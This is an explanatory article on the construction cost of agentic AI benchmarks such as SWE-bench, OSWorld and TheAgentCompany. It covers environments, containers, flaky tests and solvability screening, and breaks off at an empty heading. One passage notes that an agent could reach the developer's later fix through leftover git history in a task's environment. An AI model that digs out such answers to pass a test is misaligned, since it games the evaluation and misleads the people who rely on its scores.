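# The construction cost of agentic and long-horizon evaluation tasks

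## What an agentic task contains and how its construction cost is counted

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, scored by a common method, that researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and with people. For a long time most were question-answer items, which have a question and a stored correct answer but no environment to run. Newer benchmarks increasingly consist of agentic tasks, in which an AI system acts over many steps in a computer environment and an evaluator judges the result. The best-known example is repairing a bug in a real software project. The environment consists of the files, software, services and permissions the system works with. An agentic task that would take a skilled person many hours or days is a long-horizon task.

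Agentic tasks cost much more to produce than questions. Someone has to rebuild a working environment, show that a competent worker could finish the task from the instructions alone, and write a grader, meaning the tests, scripts, rubric or judge that decide whether the work is complete. Often someone also pays skilled people to do the same task while being timed. Benchmark makers seldom publish the full cost, and the figures they do publish cover different parts of it, so comparing them requires care about what a task contains and which expenses count as construction.

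### A question beside a bug report

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors had to submit the question, the answer, a written explanation of the solution, the academic subject, and their name and affiliation. To grade an AI system, the organisers have a language model compare the system's answer with the stored one.

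*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its 2,294 tasks from GitHub, where users of open-source software open issues to report bugs or request features. Developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the project's maintainers can merge. In each task, the AI system receives the text of an issue and the whole repository as it stood just before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the original developer's fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has broken nothing else. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

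The issue text averages 195 words. Excluding tests, the repository averages 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the original developer's fix changes about 33 of those lines.

| Component | *Humanity's Last Exam* question | SWE-bench task |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The question | The issue text, with comments that predate the fix |
| Environment | None | The repository before the fix, the right Python version, the libraries it depends on, an installation command |
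| Grader | A stored answer and a model that compares answers | Both groups of tests, the command that runs them, a script that reads each project's test output |
| Reference solution | A written explanation | The original developer's patch |
| Human time estimate | None | None at first; reviewers later added one for a subset |

The reference solution, a known correct solution, is used differently for exam questions and agentic tasks. For an exam question, an expert reviewer reads the explanation and decides whether it is right. For agentic tasks, Jimenez and colleagues ran each task's tests with and without the developer's patch, and discarded the task unless the patch made at least one failing test pass. That procedure needs a working environment, which ties the cost of checking a task to the cost of building its environment.

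SWE-bench takes its issues, fixes and tests from ordinary open-source development, so the construction cost of a task doesn't include the work of the programmer who wrote the fix. A team that invents its own tasks has to pay for that work.

SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for fairness, introduced human time estimates. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 196 of the 500 are fixes of under 15 minutes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts about 90% of them under an hour for an experienced engineer. Both figures are based on reviewers' judgements. A human baseline, a recorded and usually timed attempt by a skilled person, is a much more expensive way to estimate how long a task takes, and the evaluation organisation METR has paid for many such baselines. METR also expects outside task authors to estimate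 the time and cost for a human before building anything. Its guide for them, *Specification*, lists this estimate alongside the environment setup, prompt, solution steps and scoring method.

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that results increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The format is still in use, however. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists later benchmarks that adapt it to Java and other languages and to issues that contain images.

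A formula in a survey of agents that do office and technical work helps explain why the second column of the table is so much fuller. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the verdict on a piece of work as S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O), where T is the task, E₀ the state of the workspace at the start, τ the record of actions, E the state of the workspace at the time of the check, and O the outcome. The survey treats question answering as the minimal case, in which the agent reads its workspace but does not change it, so E equals E₀ and a grader needs only the question and the answer. Once the agent can change the workspace, someone must be able to recreate E₀ exactly for every attempt, and the grader must find evidence of success in E, which may differ each time.

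### Construction cost and running cost

Construction cost is what it takes to produce an accepted task, one that has passed all its checks and entered the benchmark. It includes person-hours, dollars and computing. Running cost is what it takes to test one AI system on the finished benchmark. It recurs with every new system, whereas construction cost is a one-time cost apart from repairs.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task for the model that Anthropic released in November 2026, at its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, calculates the cost from the prices of the text the model reads and writes, averaged over the nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index using the index's weights. Evaluations without tool use carry 30% of the weight, so the agentic tasks alone probably cost more.

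Running cost depends on both the system and the benchmark, so the benchmark's makers only partly control it. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model, cost $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at maximum effort on the same tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examined older runs on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found a median cost of $3.26 per task, with individual systems ranging from $0.08 to $32.00.

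Running agents on existing tasks can be expensive even though it produces no new tasks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs over nine benchmarks. Repeating each run eight times to measure the agents' reliability would bring that to roughly $320,000.

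Some expenses are hard to classify as either construction or evaluation costs. Before expert review, Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts to find questions that leading models would fail. The computing for those attempts is a construction cost, even though it went to running AI systems, because its purpose was to select items. Human baselines are also a construction cost, since one set of timings serves every system tested later. Grading can belong to either category. METR's guide requires task authors to state whether a person or a program will score the task and, if a person, how long scoring will take. A team that doesn't write an automatic grader saves on construction but then needs a person to score every run. Jimenez and colleagues instead did more of the work during construction, storing the test results of each reference solution so that later evaluators need not run it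 again.

### Hours, dollars and rejected candidates

Person-hours and dollars can give quite different impressions of a project's cost. *ExpertQA* (2023) paid $15 an hour to people with professional experience in their fields, whom it recruited through a crowdsourcing site, so ten hours of work came to $150. Ten hours would have come to about $1,000 at the rate for GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions. Hours better measure the effort a type of task requires, while dollars are needed for budgeting and also reflect differences in skill, country and bargaining power. Neither measures unpaid work very well, because it adds nothing to the dollar figure and usually nobody records the hours.

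The larger source of confusion is the denominator. A candidate task has been drafted or collected but has not yet passed all checks. The yield is the share of candidates that become accepted tasks. Jimenez and colleagues crawled 93,139 pull requests and found 11,407 candidates, which had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Of these, 2,294 passed validation, a yield of 20%. Dividing by all the pull requests would give 2.5%, but an automatic filter had rejected most of those at almost no cost, so the 20% figure is more useful for estimating costs.

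Yield also varied widely between projects that went through the same procedure. Of 84 candidates from the Requests library, 44 survived (52%), while 57 of 787 survived from the code checker Pylint (7%). If a candidate costs the same to process in both, an accepted Pylint task costs about seven times as much as an accepted Requests task.

Some published averages leave unclear whether the cost is per candidate task or per valid task. The automatic pipeline in *SWE-Factory* (2025) turned 671 GitHub issues into 269 valid tasks, a yield of 40%, at "an average cost of $0.045 per instance" in model fees. If that average covers all 671 issues, a valid task cost about $0.11. In a project that pays engineers, the same ambiguity could amount to thousands of dollars per task.

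### A bookkeeping identity

These distinctions fit into one line of arithmetic:

cost per accepted task = F/N + (a + e + v)/y + k·b

F is the fixed cost that all tasks share, such as a project lead's salary or the software that runs the benchmark, and N is the number of accepted tasks. For each candidate, a is the cost of authoring it, e the cost of its environment and v the cost of checking it, and y is the yield. Each accepted task receives k timed human attempts, which cost b each.

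A team that drafts n candidates and accepts N = y·n of them spends F + n(a + e + v) + N·k·b. Dividing by N and writing n/N as 1/y gives the formula above. The formula is a bookkeeping aid and does not predict how the quantities depend on each other.

The following numbers are invented. If F is $20,000 and N is 100, the shared cost is $200 per task. Each candidate costs $1,000, with $300 for authoring, $400 for the environment and $300 for the checks. Two people attempt each accepted task at $250 an attempt, which adds $500 per accepted task.

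| Yield (invented) | Candidates needed for 100 tasks | Candidate cost per accepted task | Total per accepted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | $1,250 | $1,950 |
| 50% | 200 | $2,000 | $2,700 |
| 20% | 500 | $5,000 | $5,700 |
| 10% | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,700 |

At a 20% yield, close to SWE-bench's, each dollar spent per candidate adds five dollars to the cost of an accepted task. The table also assumes that the team keeps drafting until it has 100 accepted tasks. If it stops at 200 candidates and only 20% pass, N falls to 40, the shared cost per task rises from $200 to $500, and the total per task reaches $6,000.

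The cost per accepted task also depends on when candidates are rejected. In the identity, every failed candidate costs the full $1,000, as if it failed at the last check. Suppose a quick review of the drafts rejects half of them before anyone builds an environment, and 40% of the rest pass. The overall yield is still 20%, but authoring now costs $300/0.2 = $1,500 per accepted task and the remaining work costs $700/0.4 = $1,750. Adding the $700 for shared cost and human attempts gives $3,950 instead of $5,700. Baselines can raise the estimate for the same reason. If a timed attempt shows that a task is broken, the team has already paid for the attempt, so that part of k·b should be divided by y.

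Careful authoring can pay for itself in the same way. If spending another $200 on authoring each candidate raises the yield from 20% to 30%, the middle term falls from $5,000 to $4,000.

The first term, the fixed cost per task, falls as a benchmark grows, and agentic benchmarks tend to be small. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, a refined edition of *Humanity's Last Exam*. A hypothetical fixed cost of $20,000 would come to $303 per task for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and $20 per question for HLE-Diamond.

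### What question-answer items have cost

For a question-answer item, e is close to zero and k·b usually is too, so the remaining cost is authoring, review and a share of the fixed cost.

Phan and colleagues offered a prize pool of $500,000 for their 2,500 public questions, an average of $200 each. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, so at least 1,950 of the public questions earned nothing beyond an offer of co-authorship. The $200 average covers only prize money for question writers. It leaves out the academic credit they could receive, the organisers' time and the work of the reviewers, who held graduate degrees and gave each question one to three reviews in the first of two rounds.

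The known figure for GPQA is a wage. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a study of what it costs to get correct answers from models and from people, reports that domain experts received about $100 an hour to write and validate the questions. It also gives a figure of $58 for a graduate-level question, which covers an expert answering the question in about 35 minutes but not the cost of writing it. If writing and validating a question took three hours, which is an invented number, it would cost $300 at that wage.

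Second-hand evidence about FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, gives a rough look at several cost terms together. The LessWrong commenter flying buttress found two Epoch AI job advertisements. One offered authors $300 to $1,000 per problem depending on quality, and the other offered a project lead $200,000 a year for an expected seven months, or about $117,000. The commenter assumed around 1,000 problems and estimated a total cost of $400,000 to $2 million, or $400 to $2,000 per problem. The finished benchmark had 350 problems, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Spread over 350 problems, the lead's salary alone would add about $330 to each, about as much as the lowest payment offered to authors. Epoch AI may have paid different amounts from those it advertised.

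A price per question also leaves out two of FrontierMath's expenses. The first is a human baseline, which Epoch AI paid for and which is unusual for a question-answer benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* announced 4.5 hours of problem-solving, with $150 guaranteed to each participant and a $10,000 prize pool. The second is repair after release. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% of the original set in total. The identity has no term for such repairs, which add to a benchmark's cost beyond its first budget.

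At the low end, *ExpertQA* paid $15 an hour for one stage of annotation, which took an average of 13.83 minutes per question-answer pair and so cost about $3.50 per pair before bonuses.

Yield is low for both exam questions and agentic tasks. *Humanity's Last Exam* published 2,500 of the about 13,000 questions that reached its expert reviewers, a yield of 19% (slightly higher if the private questions are counted), close to SWE-bench's 20%. But rejecting a question wastes only its author's time and a few reviews, while rejecting an agentic task can also waste an environment that someone built by hand.

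## Building the environment in which a task runs

Building an environment by hand often means getting old software to work again. A SWE-bench task may need a Python project from 2015 to install and pass its own tests. Jimenez and colleagues chose coding tasks partly because anyone can verify a solution by running unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of the code. But the tests run only on a machine with the right Python version, libraries and system programs, and the right combination is hard to work out years later. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* that Python has no universal method for installing a package and that newer releases often don't work with older code. SWE-Gym is a set of 2,438 tasks in the SWE-bench format for training agents.

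### Getting an old repository to run

Epoch AI published a walkthrough of the set-up scripts for one SWE-bench task, number 13371 from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The scripts automate work that a person would otherwise do by hand.

Task builders copy the Django repository from GitHub and reset it to the commit, or saved version, just before the fix. This task needs Python 3.6. SWE-bench uses Python 3.8 for versions 3.1 to 3.4 of the plotting library matplotlib, and Python 3.5 for versions 1.0 to 2.2. To work out what each SWE-Gym task needed, Pan and colleagues looked at the repository's configuration files, documentation and scripts for running tests automatically, as they stood when the user opened the issue.

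The next step is to install the libraries. Django's list mostly gives minimum versions, such as asgiref 3.3.2 or later, so the installer picks a suitable recent release on the day it runs. Two people who run the same script a year apart can end up with different software. Pinning (naming an exact version of every library) prevents this, but someone first has to find a set of versions that work together.

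Some projects also depend on programs outside Python. The matplotlib tasks need ImageMagick for images, ffmpeg for video and a large part of the LaTeX typesetting system. In one task these packages take up roughly 1.8 GB.

Only then can the builder run the project's tests, once on the old code and once with the developer's fix. Pan and colleagues kept a task if the fixed code passed more tests than the original. Tests may fail at this stage for reasons unrelated to the bug. The tests for older matplotlib versions, for example, have to run under an account without administrator rights.

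Small incompatibilities can take a long time to find. An engineer at Epoch AI followed the current documentation and set an option to 1 to stop pip, Python's package installer, from keeping copies of downloaded files. Some of the environments then failed to build, because the oldest tasks use Python 3.5, which comes with an old version of pip that crashes on the value 1. That version needs 0 instead. It took the engineer about a day to find this out.

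### From installation scripts to containers

The code that the SWE-bench team released in November 2023 ran its installation steps directly on each user's machine, using conda, a tool that keeps separate sets of Python versions and libraries side by side. According to SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024), the team had expected conda to be enough for reproducible results but later concluded that it left too much unspecified. Conda controls Python and its libraries, but the operating system, the command shell and many system packages still vary from user to user.

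Users had trouble with SWE-bench environments in spring 2024. On GitHub, one reported struggling to run tasks from earlier Python versions, and another reported losing the environment while running pip. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes GitHub issues, lists a report that pass-to-pass tests, which by definition should pass on the original program, failed on it. According to its instructions, users of *Fork of SWE-bench*, a modified copy of the code, have to install system packages themselves and, on some versions of Linux, change the default shell.

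An evaluator who sees only the final score can't tell such a failure from a wrong answer. OpenAI found that unreliable set-up was one of the three main problems with SWE-bench. Unit tests could fail whatever the AI system had written, so a valid solution might count as incorrect.

The team first tried to repair the scripts. According to SWE-bench's *Changelog* (2024), some evaluation configurations needed re-validation, and on 15 April 2024 the team released version 1.1.0, which pinned package versions. The team also corrected the code that reads test results for three projects. Results still varied with the platform and the user's settings. On 27 June the team released version 2.0.0, which was developed with OpenAI and runs every task in a container.

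A container is an isolated copy of a software environment that starts in the same state every time. Docker, which SWE-bench uses, builds the environment from a written recipe and stores the resulting files as an image. Each run starts a new container from that image, so an agent can delete or break anything inside it without affecting the next run.

With the new images, the reference solution consistently passed on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks (99.78%). On the other five, an AI system could fail even if it wrote exactly the developer's fix.

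An image preserves an environment only if someone stores it. SWE-bench's June 2024 release gave users recipes for building the images, and those recipes fetched packages from the internet, mostly without specifying exact versions. As Epoch AI points out, images built at different times can therefore differ, and a build fails if a package disappears. Epoch AI built 2,290 of the 2,294 images and put them online so that others could download identical copies. SWE-bench's software now includes commands to download images in advance and to check that an online store holds them (*swebench 5.0.2*).

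Containers also don't remove every difference between machines. Epoch AI's 2,290 images are for x86-64 processors, the type in most servers. It could offer only 1,819 images for arm64 processors, and it had not tested them.

### Checking that repeated runs agree

Even in a frozen environment, a test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, because it depends on timing, random numbers or the order in which tests run. Programmers call such tests flaky. Under SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule, one flaky test can decide whether a task counts as solved.

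The risk that a correct solution fails by accident grows with the number of tests. If each of n tests fails by accident with probability p, independently of the others, a correct solution passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Pan and colleagues count an average of 132.5 tests per task in SWE-bench and 760.8 in SWE-Gym. If p were 1 in 10,000, a figure invented for illustration, a correct solution would pass under SWE-bench's rule 98.7% of the time with 132.5 tests and 92.7% of the time with 760.8.

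Running the reference solution repeatedly can expose these tasks, but it takes many runs. In the example with 760.8 tests, ten runs would reveal an accidental failure only 53% of the time, and fifty runs 98% of the time. Removing a flaky test from the grader is often cheaper than discarding the task, as long as the remaining tests still check the fix.

Tests can also fail because the machine is slow or overloaded, for example when they exceed a time limit. Some newer benchmarks therefore specify the hardware along with the software. According to *Harness-of-Harness* (2026), each task in the software benchmark FrontierSWE comes with an official container image and limits on processors, memory, storage and graphics processors (GPUs). Some of the tasks need a GPU, which makes each repeated check of them more expensive.

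### What makes other environments more expensive

Tasks based on office work or ordinary computer use need much more than the single container of a typical SWE-bench task.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a small software company, with 175 tasks in software engineering, finance, administration and other departments. Its environment runs four websites together: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for project management and RocketChat for messages. The team filled them with data from real software projects and with material that co-authors with experience in the relevant jobs prepared by hand. Agents can also message simulated colleagues, which a language model plays from written profiles. By default, the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for these colleagues in every experiment, so reproducing the environment exactly depends on a commercial model that its provider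 can withdraw.

**Graphical desktops and virtual machines.** *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives agents a complete desktop with a browser, an office suite, a mail program and other applications, which they operate by mouse and keyboard. The desktop runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Many tasks begin halfway through a piece of work, with a document already open or a window at a certain size. The builders wrote instructions to recreate these states, and where an application had no convenient command they scripted the mouse and keyboard instead. If a task's original files weren't public, they made realistic replacements. Commercial software adds licensing problems, and for copyright reasons users have to activate the benchmark's 43 Windows tasks themselves.

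**Resetting state.** An agent that deletes a file or sends a message changes the starting point for the next run. If the environment is a single container, the evaluator can discard it and start another. A virtual machine can return to a snapshot, a stored copy of its complete state, but a separate snapshot for each OSWorld task would have taken gigabytes. OSWorld instead starts every task from a common machine image and uses a configuration file for each task to download the necessary files and open the right programs. In TheAgentCompany, the websites can be restored to their original data, and each task has its own setup and cleanup code.

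**Network access.** A live internet connection makes a task depend on websites that the builders don't control. Some OSWorld tasks involve facts that change, such as a paper's citation count, so the grader has to look up the current value when it checks the answer. Blocking the internet avoids this problem and prevents an agent from finding the developer's fix on GitHub. But the builders then have to install everything the agent may reasonably need or provide local copies of online services. Xu and colleagues could host their whole simulated company because they chose open-source equivalents of commercial products. If a benchmark needs a commercial website, its builders have to build or buy a replica.

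A task's environment can contain traces of the answer. The script for Django task 13371 copies the project's full history, including changes made after the fix. It then resets the files to an earlier commit and removes the link to GitHub, but this doesn't reliably delete the later commits. Epoch AI's engineer suspected that an agent could still reach them through a tag (a label on a released version) or by searching for commits without a branch. The engineer thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but possible with later ones. Agents have improved greatly since then, so a benchmark shouldn't rely on them not looking for later commits.

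An agent should have the repository's earlier commits because they help a developer understand the code. Removing only the later commits requires a separately trimmed history for each task, which takes more work and storage than deleting the entire history. The history in the Django image takes up 291 MB, and Epoch AI saved space by letting many tasks share one copy.

### Sharing one environment among many tasks

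An environment can be built for a single task, such as repairing one old version of a repository, or shared by many tasks, as OSWorld's desktop and TheAgentCompany's four websites are. In the bookkeeping identity, sharing moves spending from e, the environment cost of each candidate, to F, the fixed cost divided among all accepted tasks.

In this invented example, a shared environment takes 1,000 hours to build, plus one hour of set-up for each candidate. Building separate environments instead takes eight hours per candidate.

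| Accepted tasks | Shared, all candidates pass | Separate, all candidates pass | Shared, 20% pass | Separate, 20% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 hours | 8 hours | 55 hours | 40 hours |
| 100 | 11 hours | 8 hours | 15 hours | 40 hours |
| 500 | 3 hours | 8 hours | 7 hours | 40 hours |

If every candidate task passes, the shared environment takes less time per task than separate environments once at least 143 tasks are accepted. If only 20% pass, the threshold falls to 29. A low pass rate favours sharing because each rejected candidate wastes only an hour of set-up, rather than the time spent building an entire environment.

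SWE-bench combines the two approaches. Docker stores an image as a stack of layers, and different images can use the same lower layers. All SWE-bench tasks share a base image with common system software. About 60 environment images build on it, each adding a Python version and a set of libraries, and each task has its own image built on one of these. On average, one environment image serves 38 tasks. Django's 850 tasks share 12 environment images, or about 71 tasks per image.

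Setting up environments version by version saves work because neighbouring versions of a project need nearly the same software, so one working configuration covers many tasks. Pan and colleagues also did this for SWE-Gym. They collected 64,689 issues with fixes from 358 repositories but built environments for only 11 repositories, choosing ones with many tasks. This reduced the work but narrowed the range of software, and nearly a third of SWE-Gym's tasks come from the data-analysis library pandas.

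Sharing layers also reduces storage. The SWE-bench team put the full set of images at about 2,000 GB. Epoch AI counted each shared layer once and got 684 GiB (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB), then reduced this to 67 GiB. One change moved the copying of Django's repository into a shared layer, which shrank the part specific to task 13371 from 330 MB to 40 MB.

Later benchmarks can avoid the cost of building an environment by reusing a shared one. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) takes its four services from TheAgentCompany, and *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) adapts the OSWorld framework to Windows. Windows Agent Arena also runs its virtual machines in parallel on Microsoft's cloud, which cuts an evaluation from many hours to as little as 20 minutes. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the OSWorld desktop to generate more than 6,000 new tasks.

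Tasks that share an environment must all fit the same company or desktop, and an error in a common service can affect all of them. Parallel runs also need separate copies if agents can change the same data, so higher running costs offset some of the savings on construction.

### Reported hours

OSWorld provides the most detailed account of construction time. Nine computer science students spent more than three months and about 1,800 person-hours building the tasks. They put 650 hours into tasks within a single application, 750 into tasks that span several applications and 400 into double-checking. The average is 4.4 hours per task across all 412 tasks, or 4.9 across the 369 Ubuntu tasks alone, which leaves out the 43 Windows tasks adapted from Ubuntu ones.

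The average time differs widely between types of task. Before double-checking, the 268 Ubuntu tasks with a single application took about 2.4 hours each on average, and the 101 with several applications took about 7.4 hours.

The students also estimated the time for each kind of work. Set-up took about one hour per task, and writing and examining the evaluation script took about two. Collecting the tasks took about 400 hours in total, and four rounds of checks took another 400 or more. For 369 tasks, these figures add up to about 1,900 hours, close to the reported total. Set-up was therefore only about a fifth of the work. But the breakdown leaves out writing the software that manages the virtual machines, so 4.4 hours per task probably understates the full effort. People who had never used the applications or seen the tasks completed them in a median of 112 seconds.

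Twenty students, software engineers and project managers spent two months and about 3,000 person-hours building TheAgentCompany, an average of 17.1 hours for each of its 175 tasks. Some of the more complex tasks took more than 10 hours each to design, implement, test and verify. Xu and colleagues report only a single total, but as an illustration, 10 hours per task would account for 1,750 hours and leave 1,250 for everything else, including the simulated company that the tasks share.

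SWE-Gym needed far less human time. Configuring the software and validating the tasks took about 200 human hours and 10,000 core-hours of processor time. That is about 5 minutes of human time and 4.1 core-hours per accepted task, including work on candidates that failed validation. The stored images take up 6 TB, or roughly 2.5 GB per task. Like SWE-bench, SWE-Gym drew on work that programmers had already done, whereas TheAgentCompany needed new task descriptions, data and graders.

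*AgentSynth* estimates that tau-bench, which tests agents on customer service for shops and airlines, took two hours per task to build. This outside estimate is the usual figure for tau-bench, and it is based on the benchmark's creators having inspected more than 40 trial runs of each task, at perhaps three minutes per run. It is a lower bound because it mainly covers checking and excludes the design of the database and of the software functions the agent calls.

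| Benchmark | Human hours | Tasks | Human time per task | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | About 1,800 | 412 | 4.4 hours | Collecting tasks, set-up, evaluation scripts, checks |
| TheAgentCompany | About 3,000 | 175 | 17.1 hours | Task design, data, set-up, graders, review |
| tau-bench | No published total | – | 2 hours or more (estimate) | Inspecting trial runs |
| SWE-Gym | About 200 | 2,438 | 5 minutes | Configuring software, validating tasks |

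*AgentSynth* also converts the hours into dollars, giving $4 to $50 per task for tau-bench, $8.80 to $110 for OSWorld and $34 to $425 for TheAgentCompany. These ranges assume wages from $2 an hour, for a worker in a low-income country, to $25 an hour, for a graduate student, and don't show what the projects paid. At the $100 an hour that GPQA's question writers received, OSWorld's hours would come to about $440 per task and TheAgentCompany's to about $1,710.

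For SWE-Gym, human time probably cost more than processor time. At $25 an hour, 200 hours of work comes to $5,000, or about $2 per task. At an invented price of $0.05 per core-hour, computing would add $500, or about $0.20 per task. Automation doesn't always cost less. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that its automatic environment building cost $19.66 per task, nearly all of it for GPUs.

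## Checking that a task can be solved as stated

A task is solvable if a competent worker could complete it from the instructions given and have the grader accept the result. A working environment shows only that the task runs, so solvability needs its own checks, which have their own costs. The cheapest check, running the reference solution, covers only part of this. In SWE-bench, the developer's fix and the tests come from the same pull request, so the fix passes the tests even when the issue text leaves out something they check.

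### Solvability and difficulty

Task 14520 from scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, is small but nearly impossible to solve as stated. A user noticed that one function accepts an option called "copy" but ignores it, and asked whether they had missed something. The developers responded by marking the option as unused and due for removal. The test passes only if the code raises a deprecation warning with one exact wording, including two software version numbers. OpenAI explains that the developers arrived at that wording in the pull request discussion, which the AI system never sees. Making the option work would be a sensible response to the issue, but it would fail the test.

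SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer coding tasks designed as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, contained a similar case. The agent had to make a program list the applications installed on a Mac. If the program couldn't read an application's name, the hidden test expected it to use the folder name without the .app ending, but the instructions didn't mention this. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired edition of the benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that none of the systems they had run on the original version solved the task. Once the instructions included the rule, all five systems they tried solved it.

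A task can also be fair and very hard. Iron-codex, a candidate task for Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark of command-line work, appears to be both. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) report in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* that AI agents attempted it 33 times without a legitimate success. The median failed attempt produced about 275,000 tokens (word fragments) of output, so the agents did a lot of work before failing. The task author's own solution passed the grader. Another candidate, pipeline-tied-weights, also has a 0% pass rate, but all 18 attempts ended in a technical failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

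A task is solvable in a weak sense if some competent worker could pass it. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) use a stronger sense in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, which requires that every correct fix would pass if competent developers wrote it from the instructions, without seeing the tests or the original fix. Task 16667 from Django is solvable only in the weak sense. The issue reports that a date field crashes when someone enters an enormous year, and the test requires the repaired code to return exactly the string "0-0-0". A developer might happen to choose that string, but could also stop the crash by returning the values the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates. That fix fails the test.

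The weaker reading is easier to check because one independent success is enough. To check the stronger reading, a reviewer has to think of the other correct solutions or pay someone to write them.

### How OpenAI screened SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified used human review to try to ensure that tasks could be solved. OpenAI worked with 93 software developers experienced in Python. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used them to test applicants, who had to pass and received detailed feedback. The developers didn't need prior knowledge of the 12 projects in SWE-bench, but they had time to get to know each codebase.

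OpenAI drew 1,699 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks at random, and three developers reviewed each one separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews. Each developer scored the task on two four-point scales, one for the clarity of the issue and one for the tests. Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, summarise the scales roughly as follows.

| Label | Issue clarity | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear requirements | Tests allow for all reasonable solutions |
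| 1 | Some details missing, but an experienced developer can fill them in sensibly | Tests allow for most solutions but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, with several possible readings | Tests miss several reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Nearly impossible to solve without more information | Tests far too narrow or too broad for the issue |

The developers judged clarity from the issue text alone, without the later discussion. When judging the tests, they could also see the original developer's fix and the codebase. They estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other major problem, such as tests that are easy to game.

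OpenAI then took the most severe of the three labels on each scale. It rejected a task if either result was 2 or 3, or if any reviewer had reported another major problem, so a single reviewer could remove a task. OpenAI acknowledged that this rule discards some sound tasks, and accepted this to gain more confidence in the rest.

The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for tests that might fail a valid solution. OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of the tasks, so at least 31% had both problems. Of the remaining 539 or so, OpenAI kept 500, taking as many as possible of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour and choosing the rest at random. In one accepted task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the issue gives an expression that crashes a function and the test checks that same expression, so a reviewer scored the task 0 on both scales.

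The filter appears to have removed impossible tasks and not just difficult ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o model solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one with the best publicly available agent software. Scores also rose among tasks with similar time estimates, which would not have happened if OpenAI had only shifted the benchmark towards quick fixes.

The filter removed a larger share of the longer tasks. Reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 candidates, about 377 tasks, would take more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, so the 45 in SWE-bench Verified should be all or nearly all that passed. That is about 12% of the longer tasks, against about 37% of the shorter ones. Longer tasks involve more details that the issue may omit and more choices that the tests may settle arbitrarily. The reviewers who screened the tasks also estimated the times, and they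 may have given longer estimates to tasks they found confusing.

### What the screening cost

OpenAI hasn't published accounts for this work in its announcement. The usual figure is an outside estimate by Bhatia and colleagues, whose main subject is an automatic labeller. They assume that each candidate took four people 20 minutes each:

1,699 candidates × 4 people × 20 minutes = about 2,265 hours

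At $75 an hour, a typical rate for senior engineers on the freelance site Upwork, that comes to about $170,000. This is about 4.5 hours and $340 for each of the 500 accepted tasks. In the bookkeeping identity, checking a candidate costs $100, and a yield of 29% raises this to $340 per accepted task.

The fourth person is a moderator who settles disagreements. Bhatia and colleagues attribute both the moderator and the 20 minutes per review to OpenAI, but OpenAI's announcement mentions neither. It describes three reviewers and a fixed rule for combining their labels. Without the moderator, the estimate falls to 1,699 hours and about $127,000, or $255 per accepted task.

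The hourly rate affects the total even more. Bhatia and colleagues found rates of $45 to $150 an hour for senior engineers on Upwork, which would put the total between $102,000 and $340,000.

Under any of these assumptions, the estimate covers only the reviewing. It leaves out the 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers labelled themselves, the testing and training of applicants, the time developers spent learning each codebase, and the work on the environments, including the move to containers that summer.

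The average of $340 also combines short tasks with more expensive long ones. If each candidate cost $100 to review, an accepted task of under an hour cost about $270 and one of over an hour about $840. Longer candidates probably took longer to review, so the real gap may have been wider.

### Why more labels may not help

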